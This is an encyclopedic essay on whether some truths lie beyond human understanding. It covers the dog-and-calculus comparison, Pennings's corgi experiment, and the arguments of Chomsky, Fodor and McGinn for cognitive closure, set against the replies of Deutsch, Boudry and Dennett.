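# The limits of human understanding, and whether other minds could grasp what humans cannot

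## The dog and calculus comparison, and the terms it needs

The limits of human understanding are the truths, if there are any, that people could never grasp, no matter how long they tried or what help they had. Philosophers have argued about these limits for centuries, and more recently mathematicians and computer scientists have too. Most of them also want to know whether an animal, an alien or a machine could grasp what people cannot.

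Discussions of the limits of human understanding usually begin with a comparison to animals. A dog cannot learn calculus, the branch of mathematics that deals with rates of change. It sees thrown balls and running water, whose motion calculus describes, but has no idea that there is anything to learn. Perhaps people are in the same position with some other set of truths.

John Locke made a similar comparison in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). He supposed that the universe might hold beings whose faculties people know as little about as a worm shut in a cabinet drawer knows about human understanding. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that the limit lies in the structure of thought itself, and that people can know things only as their senses and a fixed set of categories, such as cause and substance, present them, never as they are in themselves.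 William James used the example of a dog in *Is Life Worth Living?* (1895). His terrier bites a boy, the boy's father demands damages, and the dog can watch the negotiation and the payment without suspecting that any of it concerns him. James wanted to make room for religious faith, and he suggested that human life might lie within a wider world that people cannot see, as the dog's life lies within a human world that the dog cannot see.

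In *Possible Worlds*, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1927) suspected that the universe is stranger than anyone supposes, and even "queerer than we can suppose". Writers often quote this as a statement of permanent limits. But it comes at the end of an essay about how the world would seem to creatures with other senses, and a few lines earlier Haldane predicted that people would one day manage to look at existence from the point of view of non-human minds. To Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, that prediction seems to rule out the usual reading. This conclusion is probably too hasty, since Haldane went straight on to say that there are more things than any philosophy can dream of, and he seems to have believed both in the prediction and in permanent limits.

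### The comparison as an argument

Written out in steps, the comparison runs like this:

1. Dogs cannot grasp calculus, and no amount of teaching would change that.
2. Dogs cannot notice what they are missing, because noticing it would take the concepts they lack.
3. Humans are evolved animals too, with minds that natural selection shaped for particular needs.
4. There is no good reason to think that evolution happened to stop at a mind that can grasp every truth.
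5. So some truths probably stand to people as calculus stands to dogs, and people do not notice them.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) report that Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn have all argued for some conclusion of this sort based on humanity's humble origins.

The claim about not noticing matters because people do not feel that they are missing concepts. In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2016) finds this puzzling. A creature whose only concepts were those that English expresses with words beginning with "b" would constantly see things it had no concept for, yet this never seems to happen to people.

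His answer is an analogy with whole numbers. Suppose that the integers could think, and that their only concepts were of each integer and of addition, subtraction and multiplication. Since these operations on integers always give another integer, they could answer every calculation they could pose, and they would naturally conclude that only integers exist. Yet they might be living among the rational numbers, where division is possible, and none of their calculations would ever produce one half. The analogy shows that a mind could be limited without ever encountering the limit, but it gives no reason to think that human concepts actually form a closed system of this kind.

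Wolpert, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that evolved minds should be limited because brains use a great deal of energy for their weight. Natural selection should therefore have left people with roughly the abilities they needed for foraging in Africa. If a complete science needs some ability that survival did not, we should expect people to lack it. He adds a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Every other species that has ever lived lacks the ability to understand some part of human science. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for extrapolating from an unbroken run of cases, gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next case will match the n before it. With billions of species, the probability that humans have a similar limit comes out very close to 1. The weakness of this argument is that it treats humans as just another case, even though the other species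 were judged on their ability to understand human science.

Hofweber gives a reason that does not depend on biology. On most views, what the facts are has nothing to do with what people can think. An exact match between the two would therefore be an astonishing coincidence, and it would need an explanation.

Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, takes McGinn's version of the argument to show only that its conclusion deserves to be taken seriously. He likens it to Thomas Reid's reasoning that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth in having sunlight and moons. Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel have objected that the analogy fails at the crucial point. They argue that animals cannot even understand the questions, whereas people can, and that anyone who understands a question can understand its answer. Demircioglu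 replies that some of the gaps in animal minds have nothing to do with understanding questions, and that the analogy can be based on those. Even if he is right, an argument of this type is too weak to justify the "probably" in the conclusion above.

### Four ways of failing to understand

"Cannot understand" may mean quite different things, and the first premise is only interesting on one reading. (Lack of evidence is a separate matter. Nobody will ever find out whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, to use Hofweber's example, but the question itself is perfectly clear.)

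- A mind may be unable to perceive something. Human eyes do not register ultraviolet light. Physicists understand it anyway, because their instruments turn it into something visible.
- A mind may be unable to discover something unaided. Very few students would invent calculus on their own, and a great many learn it from a teacher. The people of 40,000 years ago had much the same biology as people today, as Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, point out, and had no inkling of curved space-time.
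- A truth may be too long to follow. No one could hold everybody's phone number in mind at once, though each number is trivial.
- A mind may be unable to grasp something even with a patient teacher and unlimited time. This is how a dog stands to calculus. Nobody can offer a human example, because stating the truth in question would take the very concepts that people supposedly lack.

In 1989, McGinn defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Only a failure to understand that persists despite a patient teacher is closure in this strong sense. Our inability to see ultraviolet light or memorize phone directories is not evidence of such closure, however many similar examples we collect.

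### What the dog lacks

The central idea of calculus is the derivative, the rate at which one quantity changes with another at a single instant. A dropped ball falls about 5t² metres in t seconds. Its average speed between time t and a slightly later time t + h is the distance it covers divided by the time it takes:

(5(t + h)² − 5t²) / h = 10t + 5h

As h shrinks towards zero, the average speed approaches 10t, so after two seconds the ball is falling at 20 metres per second. This limit is the derivative. More precisely, a number L is the derivative at t if, for any margin of error, however small, the average speed over every sufficiently short span of time is within that margin of L.

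A dog watching a ball responds to its speed, but to grasp the concept of a derivative it would need ideas and abilities that nobody knows how to teach a dog. It would need the idea of one quantity depending on another, whatever the quantities are, and the idea of a ratio between their changes. It would need to think thoughts of the form "for every margin there is a span", which cover infinitely many cases at once. It would also need to apply the concept to the growth of a debt as well as to the motion of a ball.

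### Elvis and the tennis ball

Dogs can still behave as if they had solved a calculus problem. The mathematician Timothy Pennings (2003), in *Do Dogs Know Calculus?*, studied his Welsh corgi, Elvis, fetching a tennis ball from Lake Michigan. The ball lands x metres out from the shore, opposite a point C that is z metres along the beach. Elvis runs much faster than he swims, so he does best to run most of the way to C and then cut diagonally into the water, y metres short of it. If he runs at speed r and swims at speed s, the whole trip takes

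T(y) = (z − y)/r + √(x² + y²)/s

The quickest route is the one at which the derivative of T is zero, and this gives

y = x / √((r/s)² − 1)

Pennings timed Elvis over 20 metres of sand and 10 metres of water, and averaged the three fastest of five trials in each. Elvis ran at 6.40 metres per second and swam at 0.910, which makes the best entry point y = 0.144x. Pennings then spent three hours throwing the ball. Each time, he chased the dog, stuck a screwdriver into the sand where Elvis entered the water, and raced him to the ball with a tape measure. He took 35 measurements, with the ball between 4.7 and 19.2 metres from shore.

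Most of the points lie close to the predicted line, and four lie well above it. Over all the throws, y totals about 0.17 of x, so Elvis tended to jump in slightly early, by some 30 centimetres on an average throw. At his speeds, this mistake adds less than a hundredth of a second. That is impressive, but the experiment is not very demanding, because a simple plan is almost as fast as the perfect route. On an average throw with C 15 metres away, the perfect route would take about 15.1 seconds, running to C and turning right into the water about 15.3, and swimming the whole way about 21. Pennings ran no statistical test, and he left out a couple of trials in which Elvis leapt straight in and swam. The data show that Elvis chooses good routes, but they cannot show that he finds the exact minimum.

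Elvis also wouldn't need to think about minima to find the minimum. Perruchet and Gallego (2006) argued that a dog more plausibly maximises the speed at which it approaches the ball. Running along the beach, Elvis closes in on the ball at a speed of r·y/√(x² + y²), where y is now the distance he still has to go to C. This speed falls as he nears C. If he starts swimming when it drops to his swimming speed, s, then y = x/√((r/s)² − 1), which is the formula Pennings got from the derivative. So a dog that only compares these two speeds from moment to moment will enter the water at the ideal point without representing the total time.

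Pennings wrote that Elvis does not know calculus, and he compared the dog's performance to the way soap bubbles minimise their surface area.

### Concepts, limits and universal computers

A concept is a mental representation that lets a thinker sort things, draw inferences and form thoughts about them. Understanding a truth, or grasping it, means having the concepts it needs and seeing how it follows or why it holds. A person can know that something is true without understanding it. For example, a student could memorise that the distance z does not appear in the formula for Elvis's best entry point, and use this fact correctly, with no idea why it is true. A student who understands it sees that extra beach at the start adds the same running time to every route that runs along it, so it cannot change which is quickest.

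Understanding a thing is also different from being able to picture it. Boudry and colleagues give the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can count its edges and work out its symmetries, though it is doubtful that any of them can picture it as they can picture a cube. Boudry and colleagues complain that writers who argue for closure tend to confuse having an accurate theory with having an intuitive feel for it.

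A hard limit is one that a mind cannot pass, however much help or time it has. A soft limit is one that it can pass with teaching, tools, cooperation or more time. Boudry and colleagues expect that if human inquiry does reach a limit, it will be more like getting bogged down in a swamp than hitting a wall, because each step will take more effort than the last but no particular step will be impossible.

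An assisted mind is a mind together with its language, notation, instruments, computers and colleagues. A hard limit for the bare brain may be a soft one for the assisted mind. For example, no scientist could model the climate with a bare brain, but scientists with equations, computers and colleagues do it routinely. The dog comparison is a little unfair because the people in it have had schools and textbooks, and someone who grew up without language or numbers would not know calculus either. The comparison is still useful because the same schools and textbooks would not help the dog learn calculus.

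A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of rules. He showed that one such machine can imitate any other if the other machine's table is written on its tape. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. It is not a theorem, because "following fixed rules" is an informal notion, but the standard ways of making that notion precise all pick out the same calculations. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be limited by their construction, as an adding machine is, while human thought is open-ended in the way a universal computer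 is. Wolpert is more suspicious of the thesis. He thinks it mostly reflects a habit of human mathematics, which consists entirely of finite strings of symbols, and he doubts that such strings can capture all of reality. The thesis also covers only calculation, which doesn't require understanding, since a person can follow every rule in the table without knowing what the symbols mean.

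## The view that some truths are closed to human minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which the human mind could solve, and mysteries, which are beyond it. He drew this distinction in *Reflections on Language* (1975) and was still defending it four decades later.

Chomsky's main reason for believing in mysteries is biological. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) argues that whatever gives an organism its abilities also limits them. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms, legs and a mammalian visual system also prevent it from growing wings and the eyes of an insect. Without genetic constraints, the embryo would become a "shapeless amoeboid creature" whose form depended on the accidents of its surroundings. Chomsky sees no reason to think minds are any different, and he says people should be grateful for their mysteries,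 since a mind without limits would have no abilities either.

Chomsky's example is a rat in a maze that requires prime numbers. He doesn't describe the maze, but it might have food down the second, third, fifth, seventh and eleventh turnings, and so on. A rat might memorise the first few, but to go on to the thirteenth and seventeenth without being shown, it would need the concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks no amount of training would give it that concept. He cites no experiment, so the maze illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it.

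People find the same maze easy, so Chomsky speaks of mysteries for a particular kind of organism. He adds that some human mysteries are instinctive for ants and bees, which navigate in ways people cannot. This example is less helpful because it concerns an ability rather than a truth. An ant that finds its way home probably doesn't know how it does so, and a biologist may be able to work it out.

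The philosopher Owen Flanagan called views like Chomsky's "the new mysterianism". Chomsky replies that "truism" would be a better name, at least for anyone who accepts that humans are part of the organic world.

### The science-forming faculty

Chomsky models the mind in general on language. Children learn to speak quickly and with very little teaching, and he attributes this to an inborn "universal grammar" that permits only certain kinds of language. He supposes that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which gives them a limited range of hypotheses to consider. If the true theory of something falls outside that range, people will not arrive at it, though a mind with a different structure might find it obvious.

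In his review of Chomsky's 2016 book *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, Pierre Jacob doubts that science is much like language in this respect. Children learn their first language without instruction, whereas students learn scientific theories from teachers, and scientists depend on cooperation and public disagreement. A limit on the hypotheses that occur to one person may therefore not limit what a scientific community can reach. Jacob also distinguishes claiming that mysteries exist from identifying them.

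Chomsky's candidates for such truths include free will and gravity. On free will, he points in particular to the way people use language, saying new things that suit their circumstances without being caused by them. Gravity became a mystery because Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries thought that understanding a motion meant seeing how one body pushes another, as the parts of a clock do. Under Newton's law, bodies attract each other across empty space, which Newton thought absurd and Locke found inconceivable. In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, Chomsky argues that physicists never solved this mystery, but gave up the hope of an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories about it.

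Whether that counts as a failure to understand depends on how much understanding requires. A physicist can have every concept in Newton's theory, and see why it makes the planets move in ellipses, without any intuitive sense of how the Sun acts on them across space. Boudry and colleagues would say the physicist lacks only an intuition. Einstein's general relativity also replaced the theory that troubled Newton. In it, mass curves space-time and changes in gravity spread no faster than light, so Newton's particular objection, that nothing connects the two bodies, no longer applies.

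Chomsky accepts that people may go on finding better explanations forever. Unlike the physicist David Deutsch, he denies that this would make human thought unlimited, because an infinite set can still leave things out. The infinitely many English sentences include no Greek ones, and the infinitely many integers do not include all the real numbers. This is a good answer to anyone who argues from infinity alone, but like Hofweber's thinking integers, it shows only that human thought could have such a gap.

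### Fodor's epistemic boundedness

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" for the way a mind's inborn structure restricts the concepts it can acquire, and so the truths it can know. Fodor thought human minds must be bounded in this way, because any mind needs some structure before it can learn anything. Elsewhere in the book, he points out that even a Turing machine has a tape, a reader and something to control them, and that a realistic model of human thought would need much more.

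McGinn (1994) reached a similar conclusion in *The Problem of Philosophy* by surveying theories of what concepts are. If concepts are traces of sensory experience, as Locke and Hume held, then a creature's senses limit what it can think about. If they are dispositions to behave, its body limits its thought, and if they depend on causal contact with things, its surroundings do. McGinn thinks none of these theories is adequate, but he doubts that any informative theory could avoid such limits. It would have to say what having a concept requires, and some creatures might not meet those requirements.

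The fact that the human mind has a definite structure does not necessarily mean that there are truths it cannot grasp. A universal computer has a definite structure, but that structure does not restrict which programs it can run. People can also borrow concepts from one another. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms by relying on botanists, and physicists rely on instruments to pick out particles that nobody can see. If such borrowing has no limit, there may be no limit to the concepts humans can have. But a person who relies entirely on experts for the concept of a quark does not understand much about quarks, so borrowing extends what people can think about more than what they can grasp.

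Fodor himself suggested that people might not come to understand how they think and decide what to believe. He thought the mind contains modules, specialised systems that work largely on their own, such as those that analyse sentences or visual scenes. Thinking and deciding what to believe do not seem to work this way. Fodor judged that cognitive science had made almost no progress on them, and he suspected that only the modules offered serious hope of progress. He presented this as a point about practical research, not as a proof that thought is a mystery.

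### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defined cognitive closure and tried to prove that human minds are closed to one truth, the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. By his definition, he has to show that no human way of forming concepts could ever lead to that explanation.

Brain states cause conscious states, and McGinn thinks it implausible that this is a basic fact with no explanation. Nobody would accept that about life, which arose from inorganic matter in some natural way whether or not anyone can discover how. He concludes that the brain must have some natural property, which he calls P, that accounts for consciousness. He thinks there are two places to look for it, in consciousness and in the brain.

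People examine their own consciousness by introspection, which tells them directly that they are in pain or seeing yellow, but not how these experiences depend on the brain. McGinn thinks that more careful introspection would not reveal this. He thinks that analysing the concepts people already have would not reveal it either, just as biologists could not have found out how life arises by reflecting on the word "life".

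McGinn argues that perceiving the brain does not reveal P either. A surgeon looking at a living brain sees its shape, colour and texture, but not what the patient is experiencing. P could still be visible even though consciousness is not, but he predicts that his readers will be unable to imagine any perceptible property that would make clear why the brain is conscious. He thinks this is because the senses present everything as laid out in space, and no spatial arrangement seems to be the right sort of thing to explain an experience.

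The remaining route is inference, which scientists often use to discover things they cannot perceive by asking what would explain the things they can. McGinn accepts this, but he argues that such explanations stay close to the data. For example, people formed the concept of a molecule by thinking of visible objects and imagining much smaller ones. A smaller version of something in the brain would explain consciousness no better than the original. Even a freer kind of inference would introduce only what is needed to explain the data, and he claims that explaining physical data about the brain never requires anything beyond further physical properties. It does not require consciousness, or therefore the property that explains consciousness.

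Since neither introspection, perception nor inference from perception can reach P, McGinn concludes that people are closed to it.

### Why McGinn thinks that P is ordinary

McGinn does not think P is supernatural. To explain how a natural property could seem so mysterious, he describes a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. He calls this a Humean mind, after David Hume, who thought human minds were like this. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of unobservable molecules. The gas would puzzle it forever, although nothing about the gas is strange. The example also answers the objection from Dennett and Kriegel, since a Humean mind understands a question whose answer it can never grasp.

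He even suspects that P is fairly simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, and he takes it to be widespread among animals, whereas language came much later. Yet people have made more progress in explaining language. If simple things can be harder for people to understand than complicated ones, the difficulty may come from the kind of concept required.

That makes McGinn's limit different from a shortage of brainpower. He says our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be baffled, so long as they formed their concepts of the brain and the mind from perception and introspection. The same would be true of aliens. He leaves open whether any possible mind could grasp P, and says he would not be surprised if none could. His best candidate is a mind that thinks about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without drawing on perception or introspection.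 He says God's mind is perhaps like this.

### Whether the list of routes is complete

This argument works only if its list of routes is complete, and McGinn's example of numbers suggests that it isn't. If mathematical concepts come from neither perception nor introspection, as he allows, then people already have another way of forming concepts, and they apply the results to the world they perceive. Mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved space before Einstein used it to describe gravity, and nobody arrived at curved space-time by imagining a smaller version of a visible object. McGinn gives no reason why a concept of P could not be formed in the same way.

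McGinn also considers the two sources of data separately. Someone who studied only brains may never need to mention consciousness. But scientists who study consciousness also ask people what they are experiencing, and they want to know why certain experiences go with certain kinds of brain activity, so consciousness is part of what they have to explain. McGinn cannot object that people can understand a link only when a single faculty reveals both ends of it, because he rejects that idea in the same paper. He does say in a footnote that neither physical nor introspective concepts could explain the link between brain and consciousness. Even if that is true, it does not follow that people could never form a third kind of concept.

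The appeal to imagination is weaker still. If explaining consciousness takes a concept that nobody has yet, nobody can imagine the explanation now, even if the concept is only fifty years away. People once found it just as hard to imagine how mere matter could be alive, and McGinn himself compares consciousness to life when he argues that P must exist.

His argument makes it plausible that neither introspection alone nor looking at brains alone will explain consciousness, but it does not show that people could never understand the explanation.

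### The argument from bats

The philosopher Erhan Demircioglu finds two separate arguments in McGinn's paper. In *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*, he calls the one about P the "closure argument by elimination". He thinks it bound to be the more controversial of the two, and he leaves its assessment to others. He defends a shorter argument about bats, which he calls the "argument from grasping". With its premises spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

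1. To understand a theory, people must grasp all the concepts in it.
2. The theory of how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation contains the concept of that experience.
3. People can grasp this concept only if they can grasp what the experience is like.
4. They can grasp what it is like only if they can have it.
5. They cannot have it.
6. So people cannot understand the theory.

Robert Kirk objected in 1991 that McGinn was asking too much, because no theory could give people the concept of an experience they have never had. It is therefore unreasonable to call a theory unsatisfactory for failing to do so. Demircioglu replies that McGinn never calls the theory unsatisfactory. It might explain the bat's experience perfectly and still be impossible for people to understand. Requiring people to grasp a theory's concepts is also normal. Someone who has never heard of acceleration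 can understand Galileo's theory of motion, but only because the theory defines acceleration in terms of velocity and time.

Demircioglu sees just two plausible ways to escape the conclusion. One is to deny that concepts of experience of the kind McGinn has in mind exist, or at least that the theory needs them. The other is to say that people can define such concepts without having the experience, perhaps by describing its causes and effects. Anyone who rejects both must accept that people cannot understand the theory of bat experience. He does not say which option is correct.

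This argument is stronger than the one about P, but its conclusion is narrower. Demircioglu himself notes that it cannot show that people will never explain human consciousness, because they have concepts of their own experiences. It also assumes that understanding must be complete. A neuroscientist who has been blind from birth could learn which wavelengths people see as red and what happens in their brains when they see it. Most of us would say that she understood a great deal about colour vision, even if she did not know what red looks like. In the case of the bat, people likewise lack an experience rather than intelligence, since bats have the experience and nobody supposes that they have a theory of it.

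### Philosophy, memory and mathematics

In 1994, McGinn proposed that closure might also explain why philosophers make so little progress on other topics, among them the self, meaning, free will and the possibility of knowledge. On each topic, he says, they keep returning to the same four responses. They reduce the puzzling thing to something more familiar, declare that it has no explanation, resort to magic, or deny that it exists. We would expect roughly this pattern if the correct theory were beyond human reach.

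McGinn also conjectured that these topics might be so hard because people make sense of things as parts combined according to rules, as sentences consist of words and visible objects consist of molecules. This way of thinking may come from language and from how the senses represent space. Chomsky had already proposed that the human grasp of numbers is a by-product of language, since both involve building an endless series out of separate elements. But an experience does not seem to consist of neurons in the way that a sentence consists of words. So if McGinn is right, people will never understand the link between experiences and neurons.

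This supports his earlier argument by giving a single reason why every route to P might fail. He admits that the reason is speculative. Quantum physics is evidence against it. When two particles are entangled, the state of the pair does not follow from the individual states of the particles. Physicists still have an exact theory of such pairs, although they disagree about how well anyone understands it.

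McGinn's treatment of free will shows how hard it is to tell a problem that humans cannot solve from one that rests on a confused concept. In 1989, he denied that some unknowable property reconciles free will with determinism, and thought instead that the concept of free will was incoherent. Five years later, he counted free will among the topics whose true theory may be beyond us. He drew both conclusions from the same lack of progress on the same puzzle, and a long record of failure does not show which is right.

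The 1994 paper ends with the odd suggestion that human genes already contain the answers. McGinn argues that because genes hold instructions for building a conscious brain, they must represent the principles by which matter produces consciousness. In some sense, he thinks, every cell in the body "knows" more philosophy than any philosopher. This stretches the word "knows" a long way. A recipe can be enough to make bread rise without including an explanation of why it rises, and genes have no concepts for understanding what they encode.

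McGinn broadens the idea of closure further in a later blog post, *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, which lists closure of memory, attention, language, logic and mathematics, among other kinds. People forget most of what happens to them, lose track of sentences with too many embedded clauses, and cannot follow an argument with too many steps. In mathematics they face unsolved conjectures and decimals that never end. He concludes that closure is a law of nature that holds for every organism.

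Most of these are soft limits, and they have little to do with closure as he defined it in 1989, because people can still form the concepts they need. Anyone can write things down, draw a diagram of a long sentence, or check an argument one line at a time. An unsolved conjecture may be solved next year. Nobody can write out all the digits of pi, but a short formula generates as many as anyone wants, and a student can understand why it works.

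### What the biological argument supports

Even if McGinn's argument about consciousness fails, the biological argument gives a good reason to doubt that evolution equipped people to grasp everything. Chomsky goes further and claims that the abilities people have make some limits inevitable. His comparison with the body does not establish this, because acquiring one concept does not usually stop anyone from acquiring another, whereas a human embryo cannot grow wings in place of arms and still have the arms.

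In the blog post, McGinn also doubts this. He sees no obvious reason why being good at knowing some things should make a creature bad at knowing others, and notes that some animals do have eyes in the back of their heads. Like Wolpert, he thinks the better explanation is the biological resources that extra abilities would require.

But explaining the limits of understanding by the resources that mental abilities require doesn't show where those limits are. McGinn concedes that people know many things of no use for survival, because faculties that evolved for one purpose turn out to serve others. Calculus and quantum theory are examples. Nobody could have predicted from the needs of foragers that their descendants would understand these subjects, so we can't use those needs to predict what people will fail to understand.

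The body's limits are also a poor guide to what people can do with help. McGinn compares philosophers to people who hope to fly by flapping their arms. He is right that the human body is not built for flight, but people can fly in aircraft. Chomsky grants that people can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees with instruments.

A limit that came from scarce resources would also be easier to pass than the one McGinn described in 1989. If people fail to grasp something because larger or better brains required more resources than their ancestors could spare, a mind with more resources might well grasp it. On McGinn's account, people fail because they form their concepts from perception and introspection, so a mind a thousand times more powerful would fail too, unless it formed its concepts in some other way.

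## The view that people can come to understand anything explicable

Many critics of Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn accept that the human mind has a fixed structure, but deny that this puts any truth out of reach. The physicist David Deutsch makes the boldest claim, that people can understand anything that has an explanation. The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry say only that nobody has shown that anything is beyond human understanding, and that a person with good tools and colleagues can understand much more than one without them.

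### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, set out his view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He defines an explanation as a statement of what there is, what it does, and how and why. He considers an explanation good when it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil its account of the facts.

His main example is the seasons. In Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. Any other god with any other grievance would explain winter equally well. If the Greeks had learned that Australia is warm when Greece is cold, they could have added that Demeter's grief chills only the lands near her. The modern explanation is that the Earth spins on a tilted axis, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. This implies that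 the two hemispheres have opposite seasons, and if they did not, no small change to the explanation could make it fit.

Deutsch calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can create and understand any explanation there is. In his view, they acquired this ability through a "jump to universality", in which a system that has been improving in small steps suddenly gains an unlimited range. Numerals are one example. With tally marks, writing a million takes a million strokes, and the Romans needed extra symbols for large numbers. With ten digits whose values depend on their position, anyone can write any whole number. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch gives another example, washing machines. Half a century ago they ran on circuits that could do nothing else. Now they contain chips that could in principle run any program, because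 general-purpose chips became cheaper than special ones.

Deutsch thinks animals never gained the ability to understand anything explicable. He says a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no idea of making matters briefly worse in order to escape. Evolution could easily have given dogs that trick, but this would only have lengthened their list of tricks.

This raises the question of why natural selection would produce a universal explainer, since our ancestors had no use for astronomy. In Sana Labs' 2025 interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch answers that creativity evolved to help early humans learn from one another. Apes can copy a simple action, but not one with a complicated purpose. Working out what an action is for means looking for an explanation, and people could later use the same ability for astronomy.

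This is a reasonable account of how people came to explain so much, but it does not show that they can explain everything. A system is universal only within some range. The ten digits can represent every whole number, but representing one half also requires a decimal point or a fraction bar. People who used only whole numbers might not notice this limit, just as Hofweber's thinking integers would not. Mathematicians can prove that the digits can represent every whole number because they can define the whole numbers exactly. Nobody can specify all the explanations there are, so nobody can prove in the same way that human thought can reach them all.

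### Why Deutsch compares mysteries to gods

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if Rees means brains are too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that another kind of mind could understand things that people could not understand even with such help, Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

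The comparison depends on his account of good explanations. People could invoke a realm they could never explain to account for anything, just as they could invoke Demeter's moods. Such a realm would also undermine the explanations people already have. If what happens in the familiar world depends on something inexplicable, then that world only seems explicable, and only to people who avoid certain questions.

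McGinn can reply that something people cannot explain may still have an explanation. His Humean minds could never explain the pressure of a gas, but other minds can. A Humean philosopher who argued that anything Humeans cannot explain must be supernatural would be wrong about gases. Deutsch's comparison is a good objection to people who treat a mystery as an explanation, or as a reason to stop looking for one, but someone can believe that human understanding has limits without doing either.

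Deutsch also demands a reason for thinking that any given problem is insoluble. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he admits that no experiment could refute his view that people can solve every interesting problem. But he says that each claim of insolubility he has met is a bad explanation, no better than the theory that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and is now reciting prepared lines. Mathematicians, by contrast, can prove it when they say that something is impossible. Even when there is such a proof, Deutsch thinks, people may understand a great deal. If the laws of physics contained a function that no computer program could evaluate, physicists would be unable to make some predictions, but they could still write the function down, study its properties and understand the world through them.

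The demand for a reason is fair when someone claims that a particular problem is beyond human understanding, as McGinn does. It is less fair as an objection to the biological argument, which gives a reason to expect some limit without saying where it is. Similarly, we can be fairly sure that a long book contains a misprint without knowing which word is wrong.

### Speed, memory and knowledge

Deutsch told Patel that a brain can run any program that any other computer can, limited only by its speed and memory. People can overcome those limits, because any technology that let an artificial mind think faster would let people think faster too.

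Deutsch argues that if aliens had a special part of the brain that let them grasp something deeper than quantum theory, people could gain the same ability. He reasons that such a part could affect the rest of the brain only by passing signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. An artificial device could calculate which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, and a person fitted with it would be able to grasp what the aliens do. He thinks all other differences between minds are differences in knowledge, which people can learn.

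Patel asked whether the 21 to 24 per cent of Americans who, he said, score at the lowest level in a literacy survey could understand quantum computing. He said they cannot do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch replied that brain defects could not be so common, so the difference must lie in what these people have learned and want to learn. He gave the example of a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. People who think mainly in terms of pride, manliness and fear, he said, would have to learn much of a culture before they could learn about quantum computers.

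Patel objected that identical twins adopted into different families score very similarly on intelligence tests, with a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch replied that an unmeasured cause, such as how adults respond to certain children, might produce the similarity. This reply seems strained, but the correlation is not strong evidence against the claim that people are universal explainers either. The tests measure what people can do now, whereas Deutsch's claim is about what they could come to understand with the right teaching and unlimited time, which no one has tested.

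A more serious difficulty is that Deutsch counts new brain parts as help. He also told Patel that someone could probably give an ape a fully human intellect by changing its brain neuron by neuron. By that standard, an ape can understand quantum theory, and presumably a dog can learn calculus. Most of us would say that the surgery had replaced the dog's mind with a different one, but then we should say the same of a person who has to be fitted with an alien's brain part. Deutsch believes that people, unlike apes, need only more speed, memory and knowledge to understand whatever the alien understands, which is exactly what a mysterian doubts. A brain's ability to run any program doesn't prove him right, since calculation doesn't require understanding.

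The psychologist Steven Pinker has some sympathy with both sides. In 1997, he asked why anyone should expect an evolved mind to grasp every truth. Yet he told Walker that he has often quoted Deutsch's principle that any problem can be solved with the right knowledge, unless a solution would violate the laws of nature. These views are consistent, because people can solve a problem without understanding why the solution works. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

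### Dennett's argument from language

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett based his case on language. He borrowed the Library of Babel, which contains every possible book, from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. In Dennett's version, each book has 500 pages of 2,000 characters, chosen from a set of 100, so there are 100^1,000,000 books. Nearly all are gibberish, but one must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will in short, grammatical English sentences, and another must be the best on consciousness. Dennett asked why people couldn't understand those two books if they can in principle understand every English sentence.

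Dennett thinks language is what separates people from animals in this respect. He recalls a cartoon in which one hippopotamus in a swamp tells another that it keeps thinking it's Tuesday. He says no hippopotamus could have that thought, but one that could report its thoughts probably could.

Any finite set of books contains one that is at least as good as the rest, so the library is guaranteed to have a best book on consciousness, but that book may still be bad. If explaining consciousness takes a concept that nobody can express in English, the best English book on it will leave that concept out. A book can introduce new words, but a reader may parse every sentence without grasping what the new words mean, as many people have done with a physics textbook. A teacher can usually help, but a mysterian doubts that teaching would always work.

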